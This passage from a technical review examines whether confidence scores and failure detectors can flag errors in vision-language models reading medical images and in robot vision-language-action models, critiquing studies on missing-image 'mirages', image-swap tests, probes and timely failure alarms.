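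In these videos, then, the models' hidden states indicated uncertainty that their answers did not express, which better training might fix. Still, 0.91 is the highest figure, and detecting that a video hides the decisive moment is easier than detecting that a model has misread a tissue slide. A probe for answerability can't catch a wrong answer when the image contains enough information to answer correctly. The galaxy results suggest that such errors may be hard to detect, because neither varied captions nor repeated answers revealed any uncertainty, though nobody in that study probed the hidden states.

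### A test that could settle it

The two sides predict different results when a gate with one fixed threshold moves from a model's strong subjects to its weak ones. If confidence works, coverage should fall sharply on the weak subjects while the error rate among accepted answers stays about the same. If the sceptics are right, coverage will fall only a little and the error rate will climb. Most of the published evidence consists of AUROC and ECE, which can't distinguish between these outcomes.

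A decisive study would test the strongest current models on unpublished clinical images of several types, including some on which they do badly. Having specialists grade free-text answers would remove most lucky guesses. In some cases, the image should contain no visible basis for an answer. The study should compare a trained detector with the model's stated confidence and with the agreement among its sampled answers. The detector should be trained without any images of the type on which the models do worst, because the sceptics' hardest case is a kind of failure the detector has not seen.

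Suppose the threshold gives a 5% error rate overall and the gate accepts 200 histopathology answers. About 10 errors among them would be strong evidence against the sceptical view, and 30 would be strong evidence for it. If the gate accepts only a tenth of histopathology cases, as a good gate might, getting 200 accepted answers would take 2,000 cases, nearly ten times as many as Fazla and colleagues had for each type of image.

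## Does confidence depend on what is in the image?

A vision-language model can answer a question correctly while barely using the image. Most chest X-rays show no pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), so a model that always answers "no" when asked about one will usually be right. Its confidence may then reflect how rare the condition was in its training data and carry no information about the patient.

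Ordinary tests can miss a model whose confidence doesn't depend on the image. Suppose a model ignores the image and answers "no" to two questions asked about each of 1,000 patients. Pneumothorax is present in 5% of them and an enlarged heart in 40%, and the model reports a confidence of 0.95 on the first question and 0.60 on the second. It is perfectly calibrated, and because most of its wrong answers are about hearts, its AUROC is 0.75, higher than any Fazla and colleagues measured on real clinical questions. But a gate that accepts answers with confidence above 0.9 would accept every answer about pneumothorax, including the wrong ones for all 50 patients who have it. In an emergency department where 30% of patients have a pneumothorax, the model would still report a confidence of 0.95 on that question but be right only 70% of the time.

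Researchers accept that a model could behave like this, but they disagree about how close real models come to it and whether the models' confidence scores would reveal it.

### Why training allows it

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that standard training allows a model to ignore the image. Training data never contain missing or mismatched images, so the model has no examples from which to learn how to respond to them. If the question alone predicts the answer almost as well as the question and image together, a model that ignores the image can reach nearly the lowest possible training loss. With more data of the same kind, its loss would still be close to that of a model that uses the image.

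The paper also tests five commercial models on questions from ten domains. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly without the image. This count is generous, because one lucky guess among the five models is enough. Adding the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points depending on the domain, so how much models use the image probably has to be measured separately for each task.

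### Answers about images that don't exist

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, a preprint from Stanford University, gave models 200 questions about pictures without the pictures. They define a mirage as a model describing the missing picture without expressing doubt. All the leading models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a commonly used instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

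The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to give a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times per kind, in prompts that said one image was attached when none was. The model reported disease much more often than a normal result, and heart attacks and melanoma were among its most frequent diagnoses. In a hospital, a failed upload could produce a false diagnosis of a serious disease.

Asadi and colleagues also ran standard benchmarks with the images removed. Across four models and six benchmarks, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. This figure is not corrected for guessing. On yes/no questions, random guessing is right about half the time, so a model that normally scores 70% would keep about 71% of its accuracy by guessing alone.

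The table gives more detail for two models. The last column comes from a cleaned version of each test, which excludes any question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly without the image.

| Test | Model | With images | Without images | With images, cleaned test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |
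| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |

The paper states that every model's accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. These counts contradict that for Gemini 3 Pro on both biomedical tests, perhaps because the counts come from a separate run. On MicroVQA, for example, adding images more than doubled the model's accuracy.

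The cleaned scores also need careful interpretation, because the cleaned tests are harder than a neutral sample of questions that need the image. Cleaning removes the questions whose wording points to the right answer and keeps those whose wording misleads, so a model that always gave its text-only answer would score close to zero. GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

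In another experiment, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 chest X-ray questions and never showed it an X-ray. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10 percentage points. This result reveals a serious flaw in the benchmark, but it is weaker evidence about the multimodal models, which were not trained on the patterns in the benchmark's questions.

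Combining images with text evidently does not make mirages inevitable, since some models decline to answer when the image is missing. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models whether various findings were present in a chest X-ray. When no image came with the question, Gemma-4-26B declined all 1,852 times. When shown a photograph of a cat instead, it declined 1,599 times, usually replying that there was no chest. With the same prompt and no image, Qwen3-VL-32B repeated 64% of the answers it had got right with the X-ray.

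Hospitals can detect a missing image file with ordinary software, but it is harder to detect when a model ignores an image it did receive. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares each answer with the one the model gives when the image is missing, and treats the result only as a proxy for whether the model used the image. An unchanged answer is weak evidence that the model ignored the image, since a model that defaults to "no" would also say "no" after reading a normal X-ray correctly.

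### Swapping the patient

Lotfinia and colleagues ran a better test by replacing the X-ray and keeping the question. Of their 2,548 yes/no questions, 452 asked about present findings that a radiologist had marked with a box, 1,400 asked about a nearly even mix of present and absent findings, and 696 asked whether a sentence from a report described the image correctly.

Each question about a finding went through two swaps. One used another patient's X-ray with the same label for the finding, and the other used an X-ray with the opposite label. If a model had correctly answered "yes" about pneumonia, it should still say "yes" for a second patient with pneumonia and switch to "no" for a patient without it. The researchers looked at answers that had been right on the original image and computed

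$$\text{swap premium} = \text{share changed, opposite label} - \text{share changed, same label}$$

The premium is 0 for a system that gives the same answer to every image and 100 points for a perfect system. A system that answered at random would change half its answers under either swap, so subtracting the second share brings its premium to 0 as well.

All eight systems had open weights, and two were text-only models included as controls. A vision-only reference, which never received the question's wording, used features from an X-ray encoder and a separate simple classifier for each finding.

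| System | Accuracy | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label | Swap premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-only reference | 72.2% | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
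| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (no image) | 40.7% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

(The reference's accuracy covers only the 1,852 questions about findings. Some premiums differ slightly from the subtraction because of questions the system declined.)

MedGemma-27B-text, a text-only model, scored 55.3%, higher than two multimodal models, LLaVA-Med-7B and Mistral-Small-4-119B. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed some answers, but about as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed. Much of MedGemma-27B-text's score came from the 452 questions where every finding was present. It scored 91.8% on those because it answered "yes" to 93% of all questions about findings. On the 1,400 mixed questions it scored 46.4%, less than the 53.6% it would have scored by always answering "no".

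The three multimodal models that used the image changed only about half of their correct answers when an X-ray with the opposite label called for a change. Much of this failure must come from difficulty in seeing the finding, not from the wording of the question, because the vision-only reference can't read the question and also kept 40% of its answers. Some of the "opposite" X-rays may also have had the wrong label, since software extracted the labels from radiology reports.

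The size of the premium may also make the systems look better than they are, because the replacement X-rays differed from the originals in more than the finding. When both replacements had the same view as the original (front-to-back or back-to-front), the premium for the four systems that used the image ranged from 16 to 34, compared with 23 to 42 for the full set. Sicker patients usually have front-to-back X-rays taken at the bedside, so a system can learn to associate that view with disease.

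How much the systems relied on the image varied greatly by finding. The four systems changed 67–92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation under the opposite-label swap, but three of them changed only 2–6% on atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The imaginary pneumothorax model thus behaves much like real systems on some findings and very differently on others. All the systems kept the same classification on a second collection of X-rays from another hospital.

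### Confidence and the marked region

The same study provides the most direct evidence on confidence. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the region the radiologist had marked and called a correct answer grounded if the model then changed it. They then compared the model's original confidence in grounded and ungrounded answers, measured as the probability it had given to the "yes" or "no" it chose.

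| System | Mean confidence, answer changed (number) | Mean confidence, answer unchanged (number) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.979 (105) | 0.997 (247) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.823 (57) | 0.935 (268) |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 0.950 (125) | 0.997 (248) |
| Vision-only reference | 0.687 (27) | 0.912 (403) |

Confidence was, if anything, lower when the answer depended on the marked region. The researchers conclude that high confidence does not indicate such dependence, and the numbers support this, although they ran no statistical test on the comparison. These results do not establish that the models are more confident when they ignore the image.

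An answer close to the decision threshold flips more easily, whether or not it depends on the image. Suppose covering the region lowers the log-odds of "yes" by 2 on two scans. An answer with a confidence of 0.82 falls to 0.38 and becomes a "no", while one with a confidence of 0.97 falls to 0.81 and stays a "yes". The region contributed equally to both answers, but the study's definition would count only the first as grounded. The vision-only reference suggests that this happened, since it can't answer from the wording and still shows the largest gap. Measuring how far the log-odds fall would avoid the problem.

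The mask also does not reliably cover the evidence. One radiologist judged that only 58 of 120 marked boxes covered the finding's main location, and another judged that only 47 did. On 100 of the masked X-rays, one radiologist changed 38% of the correct answers and another changed 13%, while the multimodal models that used the image changed 21–28%. A person can keep an answer because other parts of the scan support it, and perhaps a model can too.

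Two other results are more worrying for a gate. Wrong answers had an average confidence between 0.81 and 0.98, depending on the system, and the systems with a language model had an ECE between 0.25 and 0.51. The study also shows that pooling questions about different findings can inflate the AUROC. MedGemma-27B-text received no images, but its probability of "yes" separated present from absent findings with an AUROC of 0.59, because some findings were present more often than others. Among cases that asked about the same finding, its AUROC was exactly 0.50. The systems that used the image had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76 in this same-finding comparison, so their probabilities did contain information about the patient.

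These AUROCs measure how well the system detects disease, not how well it detects its own errors. But if a system almost always says "no" to one question, the two AUROCs are nearly equal, because its errors are almost exactly the cases where the patient has the finding. A hospital should therefore compute AUROC separately for each question. Doing so for the imaginary model's two questions would lower the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.50.

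### When the picture is ambiguous

A model can use the image and still settle too quickly on one interpretation. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bag that a model labels a pouch. The model gives the same answer each time it is asked, so semantic entropy (the spread of meanings among repeated answers) is low. Repeated sampling varies the choice of words after the model has processed the image, so it produces little variety if the model's internal representation of the image strongly favors one answer.

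In tests on pictures designed to contradict what the question suggests, Qwen2.5-VL's wrong answers had high semantic entropy only when its internal representation of the picture was uncertain. When that representation was certain, entropy stayed low until noise was added to the picture.

Their method uses this effect. It makes ten slightly noisy copies of the image, asks the same question about each, groups the answers by meaning, and picks one typical answer per group. If group $k$ holds a share $w_k$ of the answers and $d$ is the difference in meaning between two typical answers $p_k$ and $p_{k'}$, the uncertainty is

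$$u = \sum_{k \ne k'} w_k w_{k'}\, d(p_k, p_{k'})$$

If all ten answers are "pouch", the result is 0. If seven are "pouch" and three are "bag", and the difference between the two answers is 0.8, the result is $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 \times 0.8 \approx 0.34$.

| Test | Model | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, with noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA (everyday photographs) | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.702 | 0.783 |
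| VILP (misleading questions) | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.535 | 0.650 |
| VILP | Gemma 3 | 0.660 | 0.665 |
| VLMs Are Biased (altered familiar images) | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.728 | 0.826 |
| VLMs Are Biased | Gemma 3 | 0.700 | 0.776 |

Most of the improvement came from the noise. Adding it to ordinary semantic entropy raised Qwen2.5-VL's AUROC on A-OKVQA to 0.761, and the new formula added the rest. Rewording the question also produces varied answers, but Huy and colleagues found that this variation depends more on the wording than on the image. A method that varies both the question and the image may therefore count sensitivity to phrasing as uncertainty about the image.

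It is less clear that the score measures ambiguity in particular. When the researchers added noise only to the objects mentioned in the question and answer, the AUROC was 0.791. When they added noise everywhere except those objects, it was 0.752, still above semantic entropy without noise, so some of the benefit must come from general instability or from context in the background. This does not matter for a gate that only needs to catch errors. However, none of the five tests was medical, and an AUROC of 0.650 on misleading questions would leave many confident errors undetected.

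### Driving without a view of the road

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveBench, which tests whether explanations of driving decisions depend on the camera image. The benchmark has 20,498 questions and 17 conditions: clean images, 15 kinds of damage such as fog, water splashes and lost frames, and text with no image. Twelve VLMs often did about as well without images as with clean ones.

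Unbalanced data explain part of this. In the driving questions that Xie and colleagues started from, the correct answer about the car's next movement was "going straight" 78.6% of the time. A model that always gave this answer with a confidence of 0.786 would have an ECE of 0 but would be wrong whenever the car did not go straight. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) identifies the same imbalance as a source of high accuracy without visual input. Xie and colleagues resampled the questions to balance the answers in DriveBench, but grading remained a problem. Language models graded many of the written answers, and without detailed instructions they gave high marks to plausible but made-up answers.

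DriveBench's most useful finding for a gate is that the models acknowledged damaged images only when asked about the damage directly. So they could detect some of the damage, but they didn't mention it in their driving answers. A separate question about image quality before each decision might recover that information, if there is time for it. The benchmark doesn't measure confidence scores, and it tests written answers about single frames, not control of a moving car. It dates from January 2025, so its models are several generations old.

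### Training a detector with blank images

If a normal confidence score can't separate answers that use the image from answers that don't, developers can train a detector on examples of both. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Grounded or Guessing?* with Blind-Image Contrastive Ranking (BICR), which trains a small probe network on the VLM's hidden states and leaves the VLM unchanged.

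1. The VLM processes each training question twice, once with the real image and once with a black rectangle of the same size.
2. The probe reads the hidden state just before the VLM would start to answer, and turns each version into a confidence, $\hat p_{\text{real}}$ or $\hat p_{\text{blank}}$.
3. Training rewards the probe for predicting from the real image whether the VLM's answer was right.
4. For right answers, it adds a penalty if the confidence with the real image isn't higher than with the blank one by at least a margin $\gamma$:

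$$\max\big(0,\ \gamma - (\hat p_{\text{real}} - \hat p_{\text{blank}})\big)$$

With a margin of 0.2, the penalty is 0.15 if the confidence is 0.80 with the real image and 0.75 with the image hidden. If the confidence with the image hidden falls to 0.50, there is no penalty. Once trained, the probe needs only the real image, so BICR takes no more compute to run than an ordinary probe. Xiao and colleagues' VL-Calibration also compares full and hidden images during training, but it retrains the VLM itself.

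The researchers trained the probe on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs and tested it on 30,514 questions, most of them from other collections, including 4,549 about medical images. The table shows results averaged over five VLMs.

| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model how sure it is | 0.656 | 0.275 |
| InternalInspector (probe on all layers) | 0.749 | 0.083 |
| P(I Know) (same probe, no blank images) | 0.766 | 0.093 |
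| BICR | 0.786 | 0.071 |

BICR has the best averages, but its AUROC is only 0.02 higher than that of P(I Know), an ordinary probe with the same design. The gain was 0.03 on Qwen3-VL-8B and less than 0.01 on Gemma-3-27B. Removing the blank-image penalty from BICR lowered its AUROC by 0.033, but 0.02 is the more cautious estimate of the penalty's benefit because P(I Know) was tuned with its own full search for the best settings.

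On the harder tests, including the medical one, BICR mainly improved calibration. Its advantage in ranking answers, which matters more when only a fixed number of answers can be reviewed, was less consistent. Still, some of the improvement seems to come from the intended source. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues looked separately at questions where the VLM behaved as if the image made no difference, BICR had a significantly better Brier score in 31 of 35 comparisons with other methods.

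The penalty rests on the doubtful assumption that every right answer should depend on the image. Some right answers come from the wording alone, and these are the most important ones for a detector of ungrounded answers to recognise. A hidden state can also differ between a real and a black image for reasons unrelated to the evidence, such as overall brightness. The researchers accept that the difference is necessary for grounding but not sufficient. Replacing the black image with another patient's X-ray that has the opposite label would be a harder contrast, and would force the probe to respond to the finding itself. BICR also requires access to hidden states, which rules out most rented models.

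### Measuring what the image adds to the score

These experiments suggest that accuracy or calibration on a mixed benchmark is weak evidence that a model uses the image. They don't show that current models ignore images in general, and most did not record numerical confidence. Asadi and colleagues judged only whether an answer expressed doubt. Lotfinia and colleagues recorded probabilities, but they tested no closed models and compared only confidence measured before the image changed, rather than confidence before and after the change.

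One can split the variation in a confidence score $C$ into a part due to the question $Q$ and a part due to the image:

$$\text{Var}(C) = \text{Var}\big(E[C \mid Q]\big) + E\big[\text{Var}(C \mid Q)\big]$$

The first term measures how much the score varies between questions, and the second measures how much it varies among images paired with the same question. The second term is zero for the imaginary pneumothorax model. A large second term shows that the score responds to the image, but it may be responding only to the view or the scanner brand.

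Settling the dispute would require pairs of X-rays that differ only in the finding. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest using edited images for this, and the test should record the model's confidence for both versions. Cases where the model's usual answer is wrong matter most. If a model answers "no" to a clear pneumothorax as confidently as it does to the edited, healthy lung, its confidence score can't flag the missed finding. If confidence is much lower for the image with the pneumothorax in most such pairs, a gate could catch the errors even though the model's answer stays the same.

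A hospital can run a rougher version of this test before buying a model. The swaps need only labelled X-rays and a few thousand extra questions, and they work on closed models too. The hospital could ask the model to state its confidence with each answer, then compare the results for the original and swapped images for each finding. For a finding like atelectasis, where most of the systems that used the image hardly changed their answers after the swap, the hospital could send every case to a radiologist regardless of the model's stated confidence.

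## Can a robot or vehicle detect failure in time?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) acts at once, whereas a hospital can hold a doubtful X-ray until a radiologist is free. Each movement also changes what the VLA's cameras see next, while the X-ray stays the same. For example, a slightly crooked grasp leaves a cup tilted, which makes the next movement harder. If a task took 100 movements, each with a 99% chance of being right, and any mistake ruined it, only 37% of attempts would succeed. Real robots can often recover from a slip, so this calculation exaggerates the problem, but high confidence in the next movement is still weak evidence that the whole task will succeed.

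The outcome of an attempt becomes known only at the end, and researchers usually label the whole attempt a success or a failure without marking when it went wrong. A detector has to find that moment while the robot can still stop safely or hand over control.

### An accurate warning can come too late

Let $t_a$ be the time of the alarm, $r$ the time it takes to stop or hand over, and $t_h$ the time at which the harm happens. The alarm helps only if

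$$t_a + r \le t_h$$

Detection delay is the time from when a task starts to go wrong until the alarm sounds. It is negative if the alarm sounds first. The false alarm rate per task is the share of otherwise successful tasks in which the alarm sounds. This rate can be much higher than the rate for a single check, because a detector checks many times during a task. With 20 independent checks per task and a 1% chance of a false alarm at each, the alarm would sound in about 18% of otherwise successful tasks.

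Suppose a robot arm carries a glass to a shelf 100 times and drops it 20 times. In each failure, the grip starts to slip after 8 seconds and the glass falls after 12. The arm needs 1.5 seconds to set the glass down, so an alarm later than 10.5 seconds is too late to prevent the fall.

| | Failures flagged | Time of alarm | False alarms | Attempts classified correctly | Glasses saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
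| Detector A | 19 of 20 | 12.5 s | 1 of 80 | 98 of 100 | 0 |
| Detector B | 14 of 20 | 9 s | 8 of 80 | 86 of 100 | 14 |

Detector A is far more accurate, but it can't help prevent the fall because it detects it only after it has happened. Most published scores for robot failure detectors would still be higher for Detector A, since they measure whether an alarm was correct but not whether it came early enough to act on.

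### Confidence in the next movement

Zollo and Zemel tested their score, the average probability of the selected movement tokens, on four VLAs, including the open model OpenVLA. They ran the tests in LIBERO, a simulator of household tasks for a robot arm. Each set had ten tasks with 50 starting positions per task, for a total of 500 attempts. They used no physical robots, because collecting enough real attempts to measure calibration would have cost too much.

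The score's calibration before the first movement depended on the model. OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to have a lower ECE on the tasks where they failed less often. UniVLA and NORA, which use more compressed movement tokens, showed no such clear pattern. In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured an ECE of 0.21 for the token probabilities of a later OpenVLA version before the first movement, and 0.09 halfway through the task.

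That drop fits Zollo and Zemel's main result about timing. Calibration improved sharply until about the middle of a task, then levelled off or got worse again. The gap in average confidence between successful and failed attempts was also widest around the middle. Towards the end, a robot that has already knocked over a bottle may still have high confidence in its next arm movement, although the task can no longer succeed.

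However, the middle of a task is hard to use as a trigger. Zollo and Zemel calculated the percentage completed from the final length of each attempt, which isn't available while a robot is still working. As Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAFE*, LIBERO also stops a successful attempt when the task is done but lets a failed one run until the time limit. The halfway point therefore usually comes after more seconds in a failed attempt than in a successful one, and some of the apparent improvement may reflect the extra time.

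A stop rule could take the stage of the task into account. As an illustration, not a tested policy, Zollo and Zemel propose stopping the robot only if its confidence is among the lowest 10% for that stage and its hand is close to an object. In one attempt to put a wine bottle on a rack, confidence fell early, and the rule could have stopped the arm before it knocked the bottle over. In another, confidence started low but recovered, and the robot succeeded. The rule would also have interrupted at least one successful attempt.

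Averaging over reworded instructions helps more reliably. A language model wrote 20 versions of each instruction, such as "grab the mug" for "pick up the coffee cup", and the VLA gave a confidence for each. Only the original wording controlled the arm. Averaging these confidences lowered the ordinary ECE in five of six combinations of model and tasks, by up to roughly 40% for OpenVLA. The Brier score also fell in five, but by less, so averaging seems to correct the scale of the confidence more than it helps separate successful attempts from failed ones.

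### When there are no token probabilities

Many newer VLAs generate continuous movements by flow matching. The model starts from random numbers and adjusts them in several steps to form a short planned path, called an action chunk. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, looks again and makes a new plan. Like the path from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, this path has no token probabilities to average.

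A robot can generate several paths and measure how much they differ, but this slows it down. Gu and colleagues found that π0, a flow-matching VLA, took about 1.5 times as long to produce ten samples as one, and the token-based π0-FAST took 2.2 times as long. Alternatives that need less computation use the model's internal features or compare each plan with the previous one.

### SAFE: a failure score that grows over time

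SAFE reads the internal features and works for both token-based and continuous models.

1. The researchers run the VLA on several tasks and label each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. At each time step $t$, they take the features from the model's last layer and combine them into one list of numbers, $e_t$.
3. A small network $g$ turns the list into a number, which the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps to between 0 and 1. The failure score is the running total:

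$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big)$$

4. Conformal prediction sets an upper limit for each time step, using the scores of successful attempts that the network did not train on.
5. The alarm sounds when the score crosses the limit.

If every step of an attempt adds 0.1 to the running total, the total reaches 6 after 60 steps. If each of the last ten steps adds 0.8 instead, the total reaches 13, and the alarm will probably sound. A second version replaces the running total with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps.

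If new attempts resemble the calibration attempts, a successful attempt stays below the limit throughout with a chosen probability, such as 85%. This guarantee bounds the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed failures, which are the greater danger to a person standing next to the robot.

The table shows how well the running-total version separated failed attempts from successful ones. The researchers trained it on some tasks and held others out. They also corrected for the time limit in LIBERO, because a detector that only counted seconds could otherwise have scored perfectly.

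| VLA and setting | AUROC, training tasks | AUROC, new tasks | AUROC, least probable token, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.727 | 0.735 | 0.538 |
| π0-FAST, simulation | 0.901 | 0.804 | 0.694 |
| π0, simulation | 0.735 | 0.733 | n/a |
| π0 (reproduction), second simulator | 0.895 | 0.848 | n/a |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.868 | 0.642 | 0.486 |

SAFE beat token probabilities everywhere, but on the real arm it lost most of its advantage over chance when the task was new. Gu and colleagues suggest that this drop occurred because the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. Another possible reason is that each of the 13 real tasks had 30 successes and 30 failures, so a detector that only recognised hard tasks would have scored an AUROC of 0.5. In the simulations, some tasks failed more often than others, and recognising those tasks could raise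 the score. SAFE scored an AUROC of 0.868 on real tasks it had seen before, so it can detect more than difficulty, at least on familiar tasks.

The false-alarm guarantee did not hold reliably on new tasks either. On three of the five benchmarks, successful attempts at these tasks set off the alarm more often than the chosen limit allowed. This is expected in theory, because the researchers had calibrated the limit on other tasks.

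SAFE's timing looks better. People watched videos of the failed attempts and marked when they would have taken over, and SAFE often raised its alarm before that point. With π0-FAST in LIBERO, it flagged 40% of the failures right after the first time step. That leaves plenty of time to hand over control, but nothing has gone wrong by then, so the detector must be responding to the task or the starting position. Nobody acted on the alarms, so these tests don't show how many failures stopping the robot would have prevented.

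### Detectors that need no failures

Training SAFE requires failed attempts, which can break equipment. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with two signals that need only normal data.

One signal measures how unusual the model's last-layer features $f$ are compared with those from its training data, which have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$d^2 = (f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu)$$

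A deviation counts for more in directions where the training features hardly vary. The method uses the same random starting numbers each time, so the distance reflects the scene rather than the noise that flow matching adds.

The other signal compares successive plans. Suppose the previous plan put the hand 30 cm from the base at a certain moment, and the new plan puts it at 24 cm at that same moment. If the planned movement spans 12 cm, the 6 cm mismatch is half its range. A single change may be a sensible correction, so the method averages the mismatch over time and reacts when it persists. The alarm sounds if either signal crosses its threshold.

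Seligmann and colleagues tested this on six real tasks with two VLAs and about 80 attempts per task. Disagreement between plans detected jerky movements well, while unusual features worked better when the robot kept retrying the same action or made a default movement that didn't fit the scene. Using both signals added only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step.

To measure how quickly failures are detected, the researchers record the time of the first alarm as a fraction of the attempt and count a missed failure as 1. For example, alarms at 0.2 and 0.5 and one missed failure average 0.57. They then combine these averages over thresholds with different shares of correct alarms, and a lower result is better. On the real task of stacking a T-shaped object with the VLA π0.5, unusual features and plan disagreement had the same area under the precision-recall curve, 0.95, but unusual features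 had the better time score, 0.10 compared with 0.12. The time scores can't be compared between tasks or read as a fraction of the task, because the worst possible score is lower when the robot fails more often.

VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently does the wrong thing. For example, if the robot confidently ignores part of its instruction, its features may look normal and its plans may agree perfectly with one another. The researchers say the method gives no formal safety guarantee and should not be the only protection around people.

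Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, also measure distance from the training data, but only in simulation. Their score is close to 1 when an input is far from every training example and lower when it is close to any of them. It performed about as well as disagreement between two separately trained VLAs and took as little as a fiftieth of the time to compute. Separate scores for the camera, the instruction and the arm's position can show which input is unfamiliar, so an operator would know whether to check the lens or reword the request.

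Their analysis also weakens much of the evidence from LIBERO. They found that the usual tests on its ten long tasks mainly measure how well a detector recognises which tasks the training data cover well. Within a task, chance variation in the robot's movements obscured which starting positions were harder. A detector that does well on these tests may therefore only be identifying difficult tasks, which is useful for planning but doesn't show that it can detect a slipping glass.

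### From a warning to a probability

VLAConf estimates the probability of success from how familiar a situation is. It assigns a random string of +1s and −1s to each step of the successful training demonstrations and trains a small network to predict the strings. The network can learn the string exactly if a situation occurs once, but if it occurs 100 times with different strings, the best prediction is their average, which is close to zero. The average squared entry of the prediction is about $1/n$ for a situation seen $n$ times, so a large value means that the situation was rare in the successful demonstrations.

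The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but may indicate failure after a lift. Platt scaling, fitted on labelled successes and failures, then converts the average value so far into a probability. Huang and colleagues compared it with simpler methods on π0.5 in simulation.

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always state the average success rate | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
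| Logistic regression on the features | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

The constant has the best calibration error and can't detect a single failure, just like Model A in the thousand-scan example.

VLAConf's results on a real Franka arm were much weaker. Over 151 attempts at three tasks, its Brier scores were 0.053 for placing a cup, 0.155 for putting a toy duck in a cooker, and 0.271 for folding a towel. Always predicting each task's actual success rate would have scored better, at 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250. These Brier scores therefore provide no evidence that VLAConf could tell successful attempts from failed ones within a real task. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because nobody knows the exact rates in advance, and a badly scaled confidence score can still rank attempts well.

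### Retraining the robot's own confidence

In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) tries to make OpenVLA's token probabilities reflect whether an attempt succeeds. The method pairs a moment from a successful attempt with one from a failed attempt at the same task, and trains the model until its confidence is at least 0.2 higher in the successful one.

On 100 simulated test attempts, this retraining raised the AUROC from 0.45 to 0.73 using the same summary of the token probabilities. Retraining also changes the robot's movements. The original model succeeded 58 times, and three retrained versions succeeded 58, 54 and 53 times. The drop is small enough to be chance, but a safety feature that might make the robot succeed less often needs a clear benefit. A linear probe on the unchanged model reached an AUROC of 0.64, and the test was too small to establish that retraining was better. Godwin did not test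 any alarms or interventions.

### Does acting on the warning help?

Huang and colleagues tested an intervention in simulation. When confidence was low, a stronger model took over for up to four action chunks and then returned control. The robot succeeded in 88.7% of 300 attempts without help and 94.7% when it got help in 10% of them, a gain of 18 successes from 30 handovers. Helping in a random 9% of attempts gave 89.7%, so using the confidence score to decide when to help clearly led to better-chosen moments or attempts than chance did.

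These results call for caution because the researchers chose which attempts to help after seeing the risk scores for complete unaided attempts, which a working robot can't do. More help also didn't always give better results. Success was 92.0% with handovers in 30% of attempts, but 94.0% with handovers at a fixed time in 27% of attempts. Keller and colleagues also found gains from referring uncertain cases to a stronger model, again in simulation. In both studies the helper was software that could take over instantly, whereas a person would first have to look up and work out what was happening.

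### From robot arms to cars

None of these six studies includes a vehicle, in simulation or on a road, and DriveBench tested only written answers. This work therefore provides no direct evidence that uncertainty can trigger a safe fallback in traffic. The detection methods could in principle be applied to driving models, but three differences make it risky to assume the results would carry over.

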